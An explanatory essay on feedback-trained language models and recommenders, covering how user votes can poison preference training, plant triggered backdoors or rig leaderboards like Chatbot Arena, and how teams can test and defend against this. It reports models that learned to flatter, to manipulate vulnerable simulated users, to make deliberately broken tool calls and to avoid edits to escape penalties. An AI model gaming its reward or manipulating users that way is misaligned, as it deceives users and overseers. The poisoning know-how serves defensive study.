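OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models on several reward signals at once, and it added users' votes as another signal in the April 2025 update to GPT-4o. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 generations of Meta's model behind the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger.

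The code editor Cursor updates its models several times a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025) explain how this works for its autocomplete, Tab, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain how it works for its coding model, Composer, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. GitHub announced that from April 24, 2026, it would train on data from individual subscribers to its coding assistant, Copilot, unless they opt out. *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) exempts business customers.

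| Product | Behavior used in training | New versions | Filters and checks described |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | Thumbs up and down | Five major updates in a year | Tests before release |
| Meta's AI characters | Continuing the chat within ten minutes, thumbs up | Eight public versions since July 2024 | Privacy and safety filters, removal of similar prompts, 3% cap per character |
| Cursor Tab | Accepting or rejecting a suggestion | Every 1.5 to 2 hours | None |
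| Cursor Composer | Users' responses to its work | Up to every five hours | Tests before release |
| GitHub Copilot | Accepted or modified suggestions, thumbs up and down | Not stated | Opt-out |

Behavior plays a different role in each product. Nie and colleagues get their main reward from trained annotators, because they found user signals noisy even after extensive filtering. They use predictions of the two behaviors in the table only to select training examples. For Tab, the behavior is the reward. In a simplified version that Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain give, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and no suggestion 0. If users accept with probability p, showing a suggestion earns on average

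0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so training favors showing it only if p is above 25%.

Few of the filters target dishonest users. Meta's cap on each character's share of the dataset keeps popular characters from dominating it, and removing similar prompts avoids redundancy. Both would also hinder an attacker who sent one prompt from many accounts. But the cap doesn't limit one person's share of the data about a character, so someone who creates an obscure character could supply most of its votes.

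Han and colleagues trained Meta's assistant on heart reactions and used a small safety classifier to remove hearts given to unsafe answers. This hardly helped, so they did no major filtering and relied on a separate safety reward to offset the adversarial examples. GitHub used language models to grade training samples for its edit suggestions and drop ambiguous ones, but this wouldn't remove a clear but false preference. Neither OpenAI's account nor Cursor's posts mention fabricated feedback, though the companies may have defenses they prefer not to describe.

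Voluntary votes are rare, so each one counts for more. If users heart 0.1% of messages, 10,000 answers about one topic would collect about ten hearts, and an attacker could double that with ten clicks. Behavior that all users produce as they work is harder to swamp. Cursor's Tab model handles over 400 million requests a day, so an attacker would need about four million requests a day to make up 1% of its traffic.

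### What a user can do with prompts and votes

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studied an attacker who, like any user, can only write prompts and vote on the model's answers. To spread a false claim, he must first get the model to state it. He then votes for that answer and against the true one, and the developer trains the model on his votes together with everyone else's.

The main experiments used Zephyr-7B-beta, a small open model, and KTO, a training method that uses single votes instead of pairs. Of the 2,000 training examples, 10% came from the attacker. The rest came from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset that stood in for ordinary users. One of the false claims described an animal that doesn't exist. In a test with one true and one false option, the model picked the false one 5% of the time before training and 51% or 65% of the time afterward, depending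 on the version of the attack. Its score on a general knowledge test barely changed.

A model that picked at random would score 50%, so a score of 51% means the attack removed the model's preference for the truth, which is serious, but didn't produce a preference for the falsehood. At 65%, there is some preference for the falsehood.

The researchers also tested attacks using false financial news and insecure code. In the code attack, the attacker rewarded programs that don't check the identity of the website they connect to. For comparison, the researchers tested a privileged attacker who could write the training examples himself. The figures below are for 2,000 examples, 10% of them poisoned.

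| Attack | Picks the false or insecure option | Produces it in answer to an open question |
|---|---|---|
| Privileged access, false claims | 97% | 93% |
| Votes only, imaginary animal | 51–65% | Back to its original answer |
| Votes only, false financial news | 80.7% | Back to its original answer |
| Votes only, insecure code | 53% | 60% |

On open-ended questions, which are closer to how people use a chatbot, the votes-only attacker mostly failed to spread false claims. The model kept giving its original answer in tests with up to 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000. When the attacker supplied 5,000 of 10,000 examples, the model gave the false answer 16% of the time. The *LLM Hypnosis* poster reports 11% for the animal and 8% for the news at large volumes, so the exact figure is uncertain. No single user of a popular chatbot could supply anywhere near half of all feedback.

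The insecure code result is more worrying. Hillel and colleagues suggest that shifting a model toward something it already does is easier than making it assert something new. A small model has presumably seen plenty of code that skips this check, and a programmer in a hurry might not notice that it is missing.

The attack was much weaker with DPO. The model picked the false claim in about 11% of choices and produced it in 5% of open answers. The paper calls this comparable to the effect with KTO, which seems to overstate the DPO result, given KTO's 51–65%.

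The experiments used a small open model, with a second of the same size as a check, and a fixed dataset stood in for the "ordinary users". They show that votes can affect more than a model's tone, but not that one person could do the same to a commercial chatbot, which might have safeguards that the researchers couldn't test.

### Attackers who can change the preference data

Before 2025, most research assumed an attacker with access to the preference dataset, such as an insider, a dishonest annotator or someone who publishes data that developers download. RankPoison, from 2023, flips selected labels, for example to make a model's answers longer. Also in 2023, Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr corrupted preference data to plant a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests whenever a trigger appears in the prompt. Best-of-Venom, from 2024, adds pairs of answers that favor whatever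 the attacker wants to promote.

*PoisonBench* (2024) introduced a standard test for attacks on preference data. The attacker tries to get chosen content into a model's answers in one task and to make the model less well aligned in the other.

These attackers have a large advantage over ordinary users, judging by the 93% in the first row of the table. They can attach a false answer to the question that people will later ask. A user has to write prompts that get the model to produce the falsehood, and what the model learns from those prompts may not carry over to a plain question. Someone with the whole dataset can also calculate which labels to flip, because under DPO, at least in a log-linear model, the effect of a flip depends only on the two answers.

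### Is it the number of poisoned examples that matters, or the share?

Collecting more honest feedback forces an attacker to corrupt more examples if the attack needs a fixed share of the data, but it doesn't help if the attack needs only a fixed number of examples. Research from 2025 seems to support both possibilities.

For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, among others, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on 6 to 260 billion tokens (pieces of words). They needed nearly the same number of poisoned documents to plant a backdoor whatever the size of the dataset. The largest dataset was about 43 times the size of the smallest, so the share of documents that had to be poisoned fell by about the same factor.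 They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the shorter training that follows.

*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) theoretically analyzes an attacker who adds comparisons to an existing dataset until a learner trained on the mixture behaves almost exactly as the attacker wants. The number of added comparisons required depends on the size of the existing dataset, both for DPO and for methods with a separate reward model.

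A short calculation in their setting shows how both results can hold. Suppose that the reward model scores an answer by a weighted sum of its features, and that the attacker wants a particular set of weights. Let x be the lead that these weights give to the answer recorded as preferred. Training ends at his weights only if the pulls from all the comparisons, and from the penalty on large weights, cancel out there. Measured along the direction of his weights, a fake comparison pulls with strength

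x / (1 + exp(x)),

which is never more than about 0.278. Each honest comparison pulls the other way with strength −x / (1 + exp(x)). The attacker therefore needs at least

(penalty + total opposing pull of the honest comparisons) / 0.278

fakes.

If an honest comparison contradicts the attacker's target weights by two points, x is −2 and the opposing pull is 1.76, so the attacker needs more than six fake comparisons to offset it. A thousand such honest comparisons require over 6,000 fakes, and ten thousand require over 60,000. If the target weights score both answers in an honest comparison equally, x is 0 and the attacker needs no extra fakes, even for a million such comparisons.

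The number of fake examples an attacker needs therefore grows with the amount of honest data that contradicts the attack, not with the total size of the dataset. A backdoor's trigger usually appears in almost no honest documents, so a larger dataset adds little or no data that contradicts the attack. Whatever the dataset's size, the attacker supplies close to 100% of the data on prompts with the trigger.

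The same reasoning probably explains another result from Hillel and colleagues. The model picked false financial news 34% of the time before the attack and 73% afterward, even though the poisoned examples were diluted a hundredfold with 10,000 ordinary ones. The researchers suggest that ordinary feedback can't cancel the false claim because it is largely unrelated to it. But a real chatbot would also have honest users who ask about the stock market and vote for correct answers, and the experiment doesn't test whether their votes would protect it.

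The calculation is exact only for weighted sums of fixed features. In a neural network, training on one topic can affect others, so unrelated data may help or hurt a little. Nika and colleagues also assume that the attacker has full knowledge of the setting and can find a pair of answers with any difference in features. A user who can only vote on what the model writes would usually need more examples than this attacker.

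Their comparison of training methods may matter for developers. The further the attacker's goal is from the model's starting point, the more DPO tends to stay near that point compared with training through a reward model. DPO's weak effect in *LLM Hypnosis* is consistent with this, but that experiment compared DPO with KTO, which also lacks a separate reward model.

### When sincere votes cause the problem

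An update to GPT-4o made it flatter its users, and nobody has suggested that an attacker was behind it. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, including the new reward based on user votes, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery. The other changes involved the model's memory of past chats and fresher data, so it is unclear how much the votes contributed. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

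Before releasing the update, OpenAI gave it to a small number of users and looked at their votes, their preferences in side-by-side comparisons and how they used it. The users seemed to like it. But people who vote for agreeable answers in the training data will also vote for them in a test, so the test had the same bias as the training signal. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. It released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

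Methods for handling corrupted labels would probably have helped little here, because medians, trimming and outlier filters all rely on most of the data being correct. If most voters sincerely prefer to hear that they are right, these methods will preserve that preference and may remove the few votes against it.

Han and colleagues found a milder version of this. People often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The researchers trained two models with different weights on hearts and compared them with a model trained without hearts.

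| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| High | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The model with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn, especially when the user's message was unclear. Users may have been sincere every time they gave a heart in the training data, but the hearts reflected the moment in the conversation as well as the quality of the answer. A developer who only counted hearts would have released the model that scored lowest of the three on helpfulness.

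### Models that exploit the most easily pleased users

The GPT-4o update flattered users in general, so they soon noticed. A model that flattered only the people most receptive to it would be harder to catch. Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and co-authors studied this in 2024 by training language models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom rewarded harmful behavior, such as encouraging a bad habit. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable in this way, the models learned to recognize and manipulate them while behaving normally with everyone else.

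The arithmetic of rewards explains why 2% can be enough. Suppose that a manipulative answer raises the average vote by 0.5 among vulnerable users and lowers it by 0.3 among the others. A model that manipulates everyone changes its average reward by

0.02 × 0.5 − 0.98 × 0.3 = −0.284,

so training discourages this. A model that can tell the two groups apart and manipulates only the vulnerable gains 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01. The gain is small, but nothing in the votes opposes it. The other 98% of users never see the manipulative answers and so can't vote against them.

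The researchers also tried to prevent this with additional safety training and with a second language model that filtered the training data. These measures helped in some cases but led to subtler manipulation in others. Because language models simulated the users, the study shows that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation but does not measure how often it happens with real people.

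In their post on Composer, Jackson and colleagues are more optimistic about real users. They argue that people trying to get work done are less forgiving than a simulated test, so each attempt to exploit the reward becomes something like a bug report. This seems reasonable for programmers, who often find out quickly when code doesn't work. The argument is less convincing for people who ask a chatbot for comfort or advice, because they may never learn that the answer was bad.

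Filtering can create new problems, even when no user has done anything wrong. Cursor originally discarded training examples in which its model, Composer, had incorrectly called a tool, such as one for reading files. Composer then learned to make broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because those attempts never received a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. Composer also learned, again through no fault of users, to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that Composer was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

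### Rigged votes on public leaderboards

Votes on chatbot answers also determine public rankings of models. On Chatbot Arena, the best known of these rankings, visitors see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site then turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model. A high rank is good publicity, so developers and their supporters have a motive to cheat.

On the scale that the site uses, a lead of 10 points corresponds to a 51.4% chance of winning a vote. Suppose that a model has won half of 10,000 votes against opponents of average strength. To gain 10 points, it needs about 300 extra wins, since

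(5,000 + 300) / (10,000 + 300) = 51.5%.

That may be enough to pass a close competitor, just as a few fake likes can reverse two items with similar like rates.

The site hides the models' names to make manipulating the ranking difficult. In early 2025, Yangsibo Huang and co-authors showed that an attacker could identify the model behind an answer with more than 95% accuracy. In their offline simulation, roughly a thousand votes were enough to change the ranking. The researchers worked with the site's developers on defenses, so an attack may be harder now.

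Besides the hidden names, an attacker has to deal with how rarely his favorite model appears. With close to 200 models on the site, each appears in only about 1% of comparisons, so if he waited for his favorite, he would need about 30,000 comparisons to cast 300 useful votes. Rui Min and co-authors found in 2025 that votes between two other models can also move his favorite up or down the ranking, because all the scores are linked. In simulations with about 1.7 million past votes, a few hundred rigged votes were enough to improve a model's rank.

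Leaderboard votes can also affect training indirectly. If a developer tries several versions of a model on a leaderboard and releases the one with the highest score, anyone who rigs the votes can influence that choice.

### Which recommender lessons carry over?

The lesson about rare items carries over most directly, with topics in place of items. A small company, a new software library or a person with an unusual name may come up in only a handful of rated conversations, so a few dozen dishonest votes could outweigh all the honest ones.

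Limiting each account's influence should also help, provided that accounts take money or effort to create. If all of an account's votes on a topic count as one, an attacker needs a hundred accounts to cast a hundred votes. R3M doesn't have this effect because it limits the influence of each label rather than each account.

Unlike a newly listed product, a language model is protected by what it learned before anyone voted. This works somewhat like shrinkage toward a prior, and it may be why Zephyr kept returning to its original answers to open questions. The protection is probably weakest where the original training data contain little relevant material or already contain the behavior the attacker wants, as with insecure code.

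A seller who injects fake clicks uploads the product he wants to promote, but a chatbot user can vote only on text that the model writes. The user's votes may reach further, though, because a vote on an answer changes weights that the model uses for every subject, while a fake click mainly affects one item and its neighbors. *LLM Hypnosis* reports some of this spillover, with the model picking false claims in prompts that looked quite different from those the attacker had used.

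Developers can check many of a language model's answers regardless of how many people voted for them. A fact checker can find out whether the stock market fell by 9%, and a simple program can find code that skips a security check. Recommender engineers have no similar way to prove that a user didn't enjoy a video. These checks offer little help with tone or advice, where the GPT-4o update went wrong.

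Some of the strongest guarantees for recommenders are too expensive to extend to large language models. PORE, for example, needs 100,000 separately trained recommenders, and nobody could afford to train that many language models.

Mistakes are also harder to undo. A platform that discovers fake clicks can delete them and recompute its like rates. If a developer updates a model every five hours, and each version builds on the last, fake votes discovered after a month may have influenced about 144 versions. The developer can restore a version from before the attack and lose a month of honest feedback, or keep the current version and try to train the effect away without knowing exactly what it was.

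## How can a team test a learner against strategic corruption?

Since fake votes are hard to remove from a trained model, a team needs to know beforehand how much harm they could do. The usual check is accuracy on records held out of training. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, measured how much corruption this check can miss.

### Why ordinary checks miss the problem

Wu trained two reward models on Anthropic's helpful-harmless dataset after swapping the preferred and rejected answers in a random share of its 160,800 training pairs. The models were DeBERTa, with 86 million parameters, and a version of Gemma 2 with two billion. Wu left the 8,552 test pairs unchanged. The table gives the results for DeBERTa.

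| Labels swapped | Drop in accuracy | Test pairs ranked differently from the clean model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11% |
| 20% | 2.5 points | – |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 44% |

At a swap rate of 30%, accuracy was still above 61%. It fell to chance only at 50%. The last column shows why accuracy is such a weak alarm. With 10% of labels swapped, about 6% of test pairs went from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right, and the two changes nearly cancelled. (Two clean training runs would probably also disagree on some pairs.)

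The average margin (the chosen answer's score minus the rejected one's) shrank much faster. Wu estimates that the margin halves for DeBERTa when 16.3% of labels are swapped, and for Gemma when 32.6% are. Random flips should have roughly this effect. A team could track the margin, but it would have to know what margin clean data would give.

The weaker signal also led to worse choices. For each of 200 prompts, a language model wrote 64 answers, the corrupted reward model picked the one it scored highest, and the clean reward model graded that pick. Picking the best of 64 gained 0.335 points with clean labels and almost nothing with 50% of labels swapped. Yet every corrupted model's own scores kept rising as the number of answers grew, so a developer watching those scores would have seen steady improvement. The grader was also a reward model, so these results don't show how people would have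 rated the answers.

Wu also swapped 30% of the pairs, selected by margin. Swapping those with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the signal in both models and changed DeBERTa's ranking of 40% of the test pairs. Swapping those with the largest margins changed 23%, not much more than random swaps did. Pathmanathan and colleagues found nearly the opposite with DPO, where flipping the clearest pairs was the most effective attack. The two studies used different training methods and measures, and it isn't clear which difference explains the disagreement, so a test should include both kinds of selection. Neither study concentrated the false labels on one topic.

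Wu's test set also had no added errors, which made corruption easier to notice than on a live platform, where held-out records contain fake clicks too.

### Describe the injector first

The US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies attackers by their goals, capabilities and knowledge. A white-box attacker knows the data and the model, a black-box attacker can only use the system like anyone else, and a gray-box attacker is somewhere in between. A test needs a written description of the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For example, the attacker might be a seller who wants his novel in the top 20 for people who buy crime fiction. He can read public reviews but not the click log, and he has 50 accounts for a month.

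The budget should count accounts as well as events, because a platform can limit what each account does. Yangsibo Huang and co-authors did this for Chatbot Arena in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025). In their simulation, moving the fifth-ranked model to first place took 3,127 votes, but the attacker had to submit about 206,000 prompts to cast them because his model rarely appeared. He would need 2,060 accounts if the site allowed each one 100 prompts, but only one account if there were no limits. Without limits, his main expense would be about $440 to train the classifier that recognizes his model.

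A team can also calculate the smallest budget an injector needs to succeed. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) did this in *Gaming Consensus* for Community Notes, the system on X in which users attach corrections to misleading posts. X shows a note publicly only if people who usually disagree rate it helpful. An injector therefore has his accounts rate other notes first, so that they appear to hold different views, and then has them all rate his note helpful.

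Selvam and colleagues found that fewer than ten ratings could push up to 10.7% of notes with below-median scores over the threshold if the attacking accounts can take any position real users hold. The share falls to 7.0% if the accounts are limited to the narrower range that simulated attackers reached. The researchers estimate that attacking one note costs $30.50, nearly all of it for ten phone-verified accounts. This estimate doesn't seem to include the preparatory ratings, which would add about $50 if every account rated 100 notes at the researchers' price of five cents per rating. It also covers only the core algorithm, without X's other safeguards. Several of the researchers work on Community Notes.

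### Measure harm at the target

An attack that puts one item in the top ten for 5% of users replaces one recommendation in 200, so the share of good recommendations can't fall by more than half a percentage point, even if every displaced item was good. The attacker also has a reason to keep overall quality high. *Precision Profile Pollution Attack on Sequential Recommenders via Influence Function* points out that a drop in quality can reveal an attack, and that only a recommender that works well can promote an item to many people.

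In their survey of poisoning attacks, Wang and colleagues therefore list measures for the target item separately from those for overall quality. Even for the target item, a single measure can be misleading. In one test by Mao and colleagues, the attack put the promoted book in the top 20 for 0.36% of the targeted users but left it near the bottom for nearly everyone else, with an average position of about 20,338th out of 20,679.

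Attack success also varies widely between targets, which an average does not show. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran 900 attacks on an image classifier, each designed to make it mislabel one particular picture. The average success rate was 79%, but 59% of the attacks always worked and 17% worked less than 40% of the time. Pictures that the clean model classified inconsistently during training were easier to attack. A recommender team could look for items whose rank changes whenever it retrains the model, and test those first.

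### Compare attacks at the same budget

At a minimum, a team should train the learner on four versions of the log:

1. The log as it is.
2. The log with random false labels.
3. The log with the same number of false labels aimed at one item or topic by a simple rule.
4. The log with the same number again, chosen by an optimization algorithm.

The second and third versions differ only in targeting, and the third and fourth differ only in how cleverly the attacker chose the labels. Without the third version, a team might blame optimization for damage that any targeted attack would do. Each version needs several training runs, because two runs on clean labels can differ by as much as a small attack changes the results.

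Many published tests of defenses stop at the second version or use a crude form of the third. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) warns that such tests can drastically underestimate how vulnerable a language model is. Finding a stronger set of poisoned examples took about 76 GPU-hours for one small benchmark, an amount of compute available to most developers and many attackers.

### Let the injector respond

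Koh and colleagues showed that filters that work against a fixed attack can fail once the attacker takes them into account. The team should therefore give the simulated injector information about the defense and let it attack again.

The Chatbot Arena study tested its detection methods against an attacker who changed his strategy. The first detector compared a user's votes with those expected from honest users. It caught the attacker when he voted for his own model and chose randomly between all others, but he easily escaped when he followed the public ranking in those other comparisons. The researchers then simulated a site that publishes a slightly falsified ranking, so that anyone who copies it stands out. This caught the attacker, but the noise needed to expose him also made the ranking less accurate for everyone else. The researchers concede that someone who hires enough real people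 to cast otherwise honest votes could avoid detection altogether.

A team should also test a learner with no defense. In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026), some defended models did worse under attack than an unprotected one, even though the attacker didn't know which defense was in use. Checking the data may not be enough. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) created poisoned training data for language models, and the data survived 11 defenses, including paraphrasing every example. They recommend auditing the trained model too.

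### Count the cost to honest users

A detector can have a false positive rate that looks small and still flag mostly honest people. In Fang and colleagues' test on movie ratings, there was one fake account for every 100 real ones. For every 1,000 real users, the classifier flagged about six optimized fakes and 50 real people, so roughly nine in ten flagged accounts were genuine.

Defenses can also slow a system down. Selvam and colleagues note that requiring more ratings for each Community Note would make manipulation harder but delay accurate notes, which are meant to correct posts quickly. Stricter identity checks would exclude some legitimate contributors. For a recommender, the team should measure how many honest sellers have items that lose rank and how many impressions a good new item needs before it can rise. It should take both measurements on a log without added fakes, since the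 system will run under those conditions most of the time.

### What trusted data add

All these simulations start from a log that the team assumes is clean. To check that assumption, the team needs some responses that an injector can't easily produce. Several sources can provide such responses, but each has a weakness.

Requiring a verified purchase makes each fake label cost money, but a seller can still buy his own product. Buyers are also a skewed sample, because they already liked the look of the item.

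**Paid raters** have known identities, but they may not share users' tastes. The 50 people Wu recruited agreed with the existing labels in the helpful-harmless dataset only 56% of the time, so a disagreement is weak evidence that a label is fake. When Wu showed these raters the answer they had rejected and told them it was their choice, they failed to notice in 91% of 200 trials. Asking people to confirm a label is therefore a poor check, and they should instead judge the pair again without seeing the label.

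**Randomized exposure** means that the platform chooses who sees or rates an item. X now recomputes each note's score using only ratings it requested from contributors, and holds the note back if the new score differs too much from the original. Selvam and colleagues calculate that if X samples 1% of contributors, an injector needs about a hundred times as many accounts. Sampling works less well if few honest users respond. If an injector controls 1% of the accounts and always responds, while honest users respond 5% of the time, the injector supplies about 17% of the responses.

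The binomial formula shows how large such a sample must be. If a share p of users like an item, the share among n independent responses has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). Suppose the log shows a like rate of 60% but the true rate is 50%. With 96 responses, the 95% margin of error is about ten points, so the sample would reveal this shift only about half the time. To reveal it 80% of the time, with a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing is wrong, the team needs

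n = [(1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4) + 0.84 × √(0.5 × 0.5)) / 0.1]² ≈ 190.

This assumes that the log is large enough for sampling error not to matter. Detecting a five-point shift, enough to bring a 55% item level with a 60% rival, takes about 760 responses. With 20 responses, a team can reliably detect only shifts of about 31 points or more, so new items are almost unprotected.

Checking many items also requires a stricter threshold to limit false alarms. For the larger checks, the table uses thresholds that keep the expected number of false alarms at one.

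| Items checked | False-alarm rate per item | Trusted responses per item | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 190 | 190 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 410 | 410,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 790 | 790 million |

No platform will collect 790 million trusted responses for this purpose. A platform can instead reserve trusted responses for items about to reach a prominent place, or pool them by topic, though pooling can hide an attack on a single item.

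### Signs in the log and their false alarms

Fabricated engagement tends to be more targeted and more correlated than accidental error, but honest people can produce each of its signs too.

| Sign of fabrication | Honest cause | Further check |
|---|---|---|
| A burst of labels on one item | A news story or viral post | Did the accounts act together before the story? |
| The same accounts support several items | Fans of one author or band | Do the items share anything besides a seller? |
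| Many accounts use one internet address | A university or office | Do the accounts otherwise behave differently? |
| A voter always favors one option | Real preference, or chance | Do voters chosen at random agree? |
| The log and a trusted sample disagree | The two groups have different tastes | Does the gap remain among similar users? |

News events are a common source of false alarms. When a business attracts public attention, the review site Yelp may place an alert and temporarily stop people from posting about it. In 2024, Yelp placed 920 of these alerts and removed more than 56,900 reviews. The number of alerts rose by 58% in 2025, according to Yelp (2026), and three-quarters of the incidents involved viral social media posts. Many of the people posting were presumably sincere, but were reacting to the news rather than to their own experience as customers. Yelp has a separate alert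 for suspected fraud, such as many positive reviews from one internet address. Localogy's *Yelp Demonstrates Investment in Platform Trust & Safety* (2024) reports 589 of these in 2023. The distinction isn't perfect, because an injector can wait for a news story and hide fake reviews among the sincere ones.

*Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) suggests looking for voters who always improve one model's rank, since honest votes on unrelated models should have mixed effects. But this check can also flag honest voters. If a model wins half its comparisons, about one honest voter in a thousand will favor it ten times out of ten, which is nearly 1,000 people in a million. The paper also describes a manipulation in which every vote is honest. The attacker submits mostly prompts that suit his model, so a search for dishonest votes would miss him. A check on the mix of prompts might reveal him, but it might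 also flag honest users with similar prompts, such as a mathematics class.

A platform can also test for adaptation by quietly changing its filter for a random half of items. Accidental taps should continue at the same rate in both halves, while an injector whose labels stop working may send more of them or change their timing. Honest sellers who lose rank may also react, for instance by asking their customers for reviews. If nothing changes, the injector may not have noticed yet.
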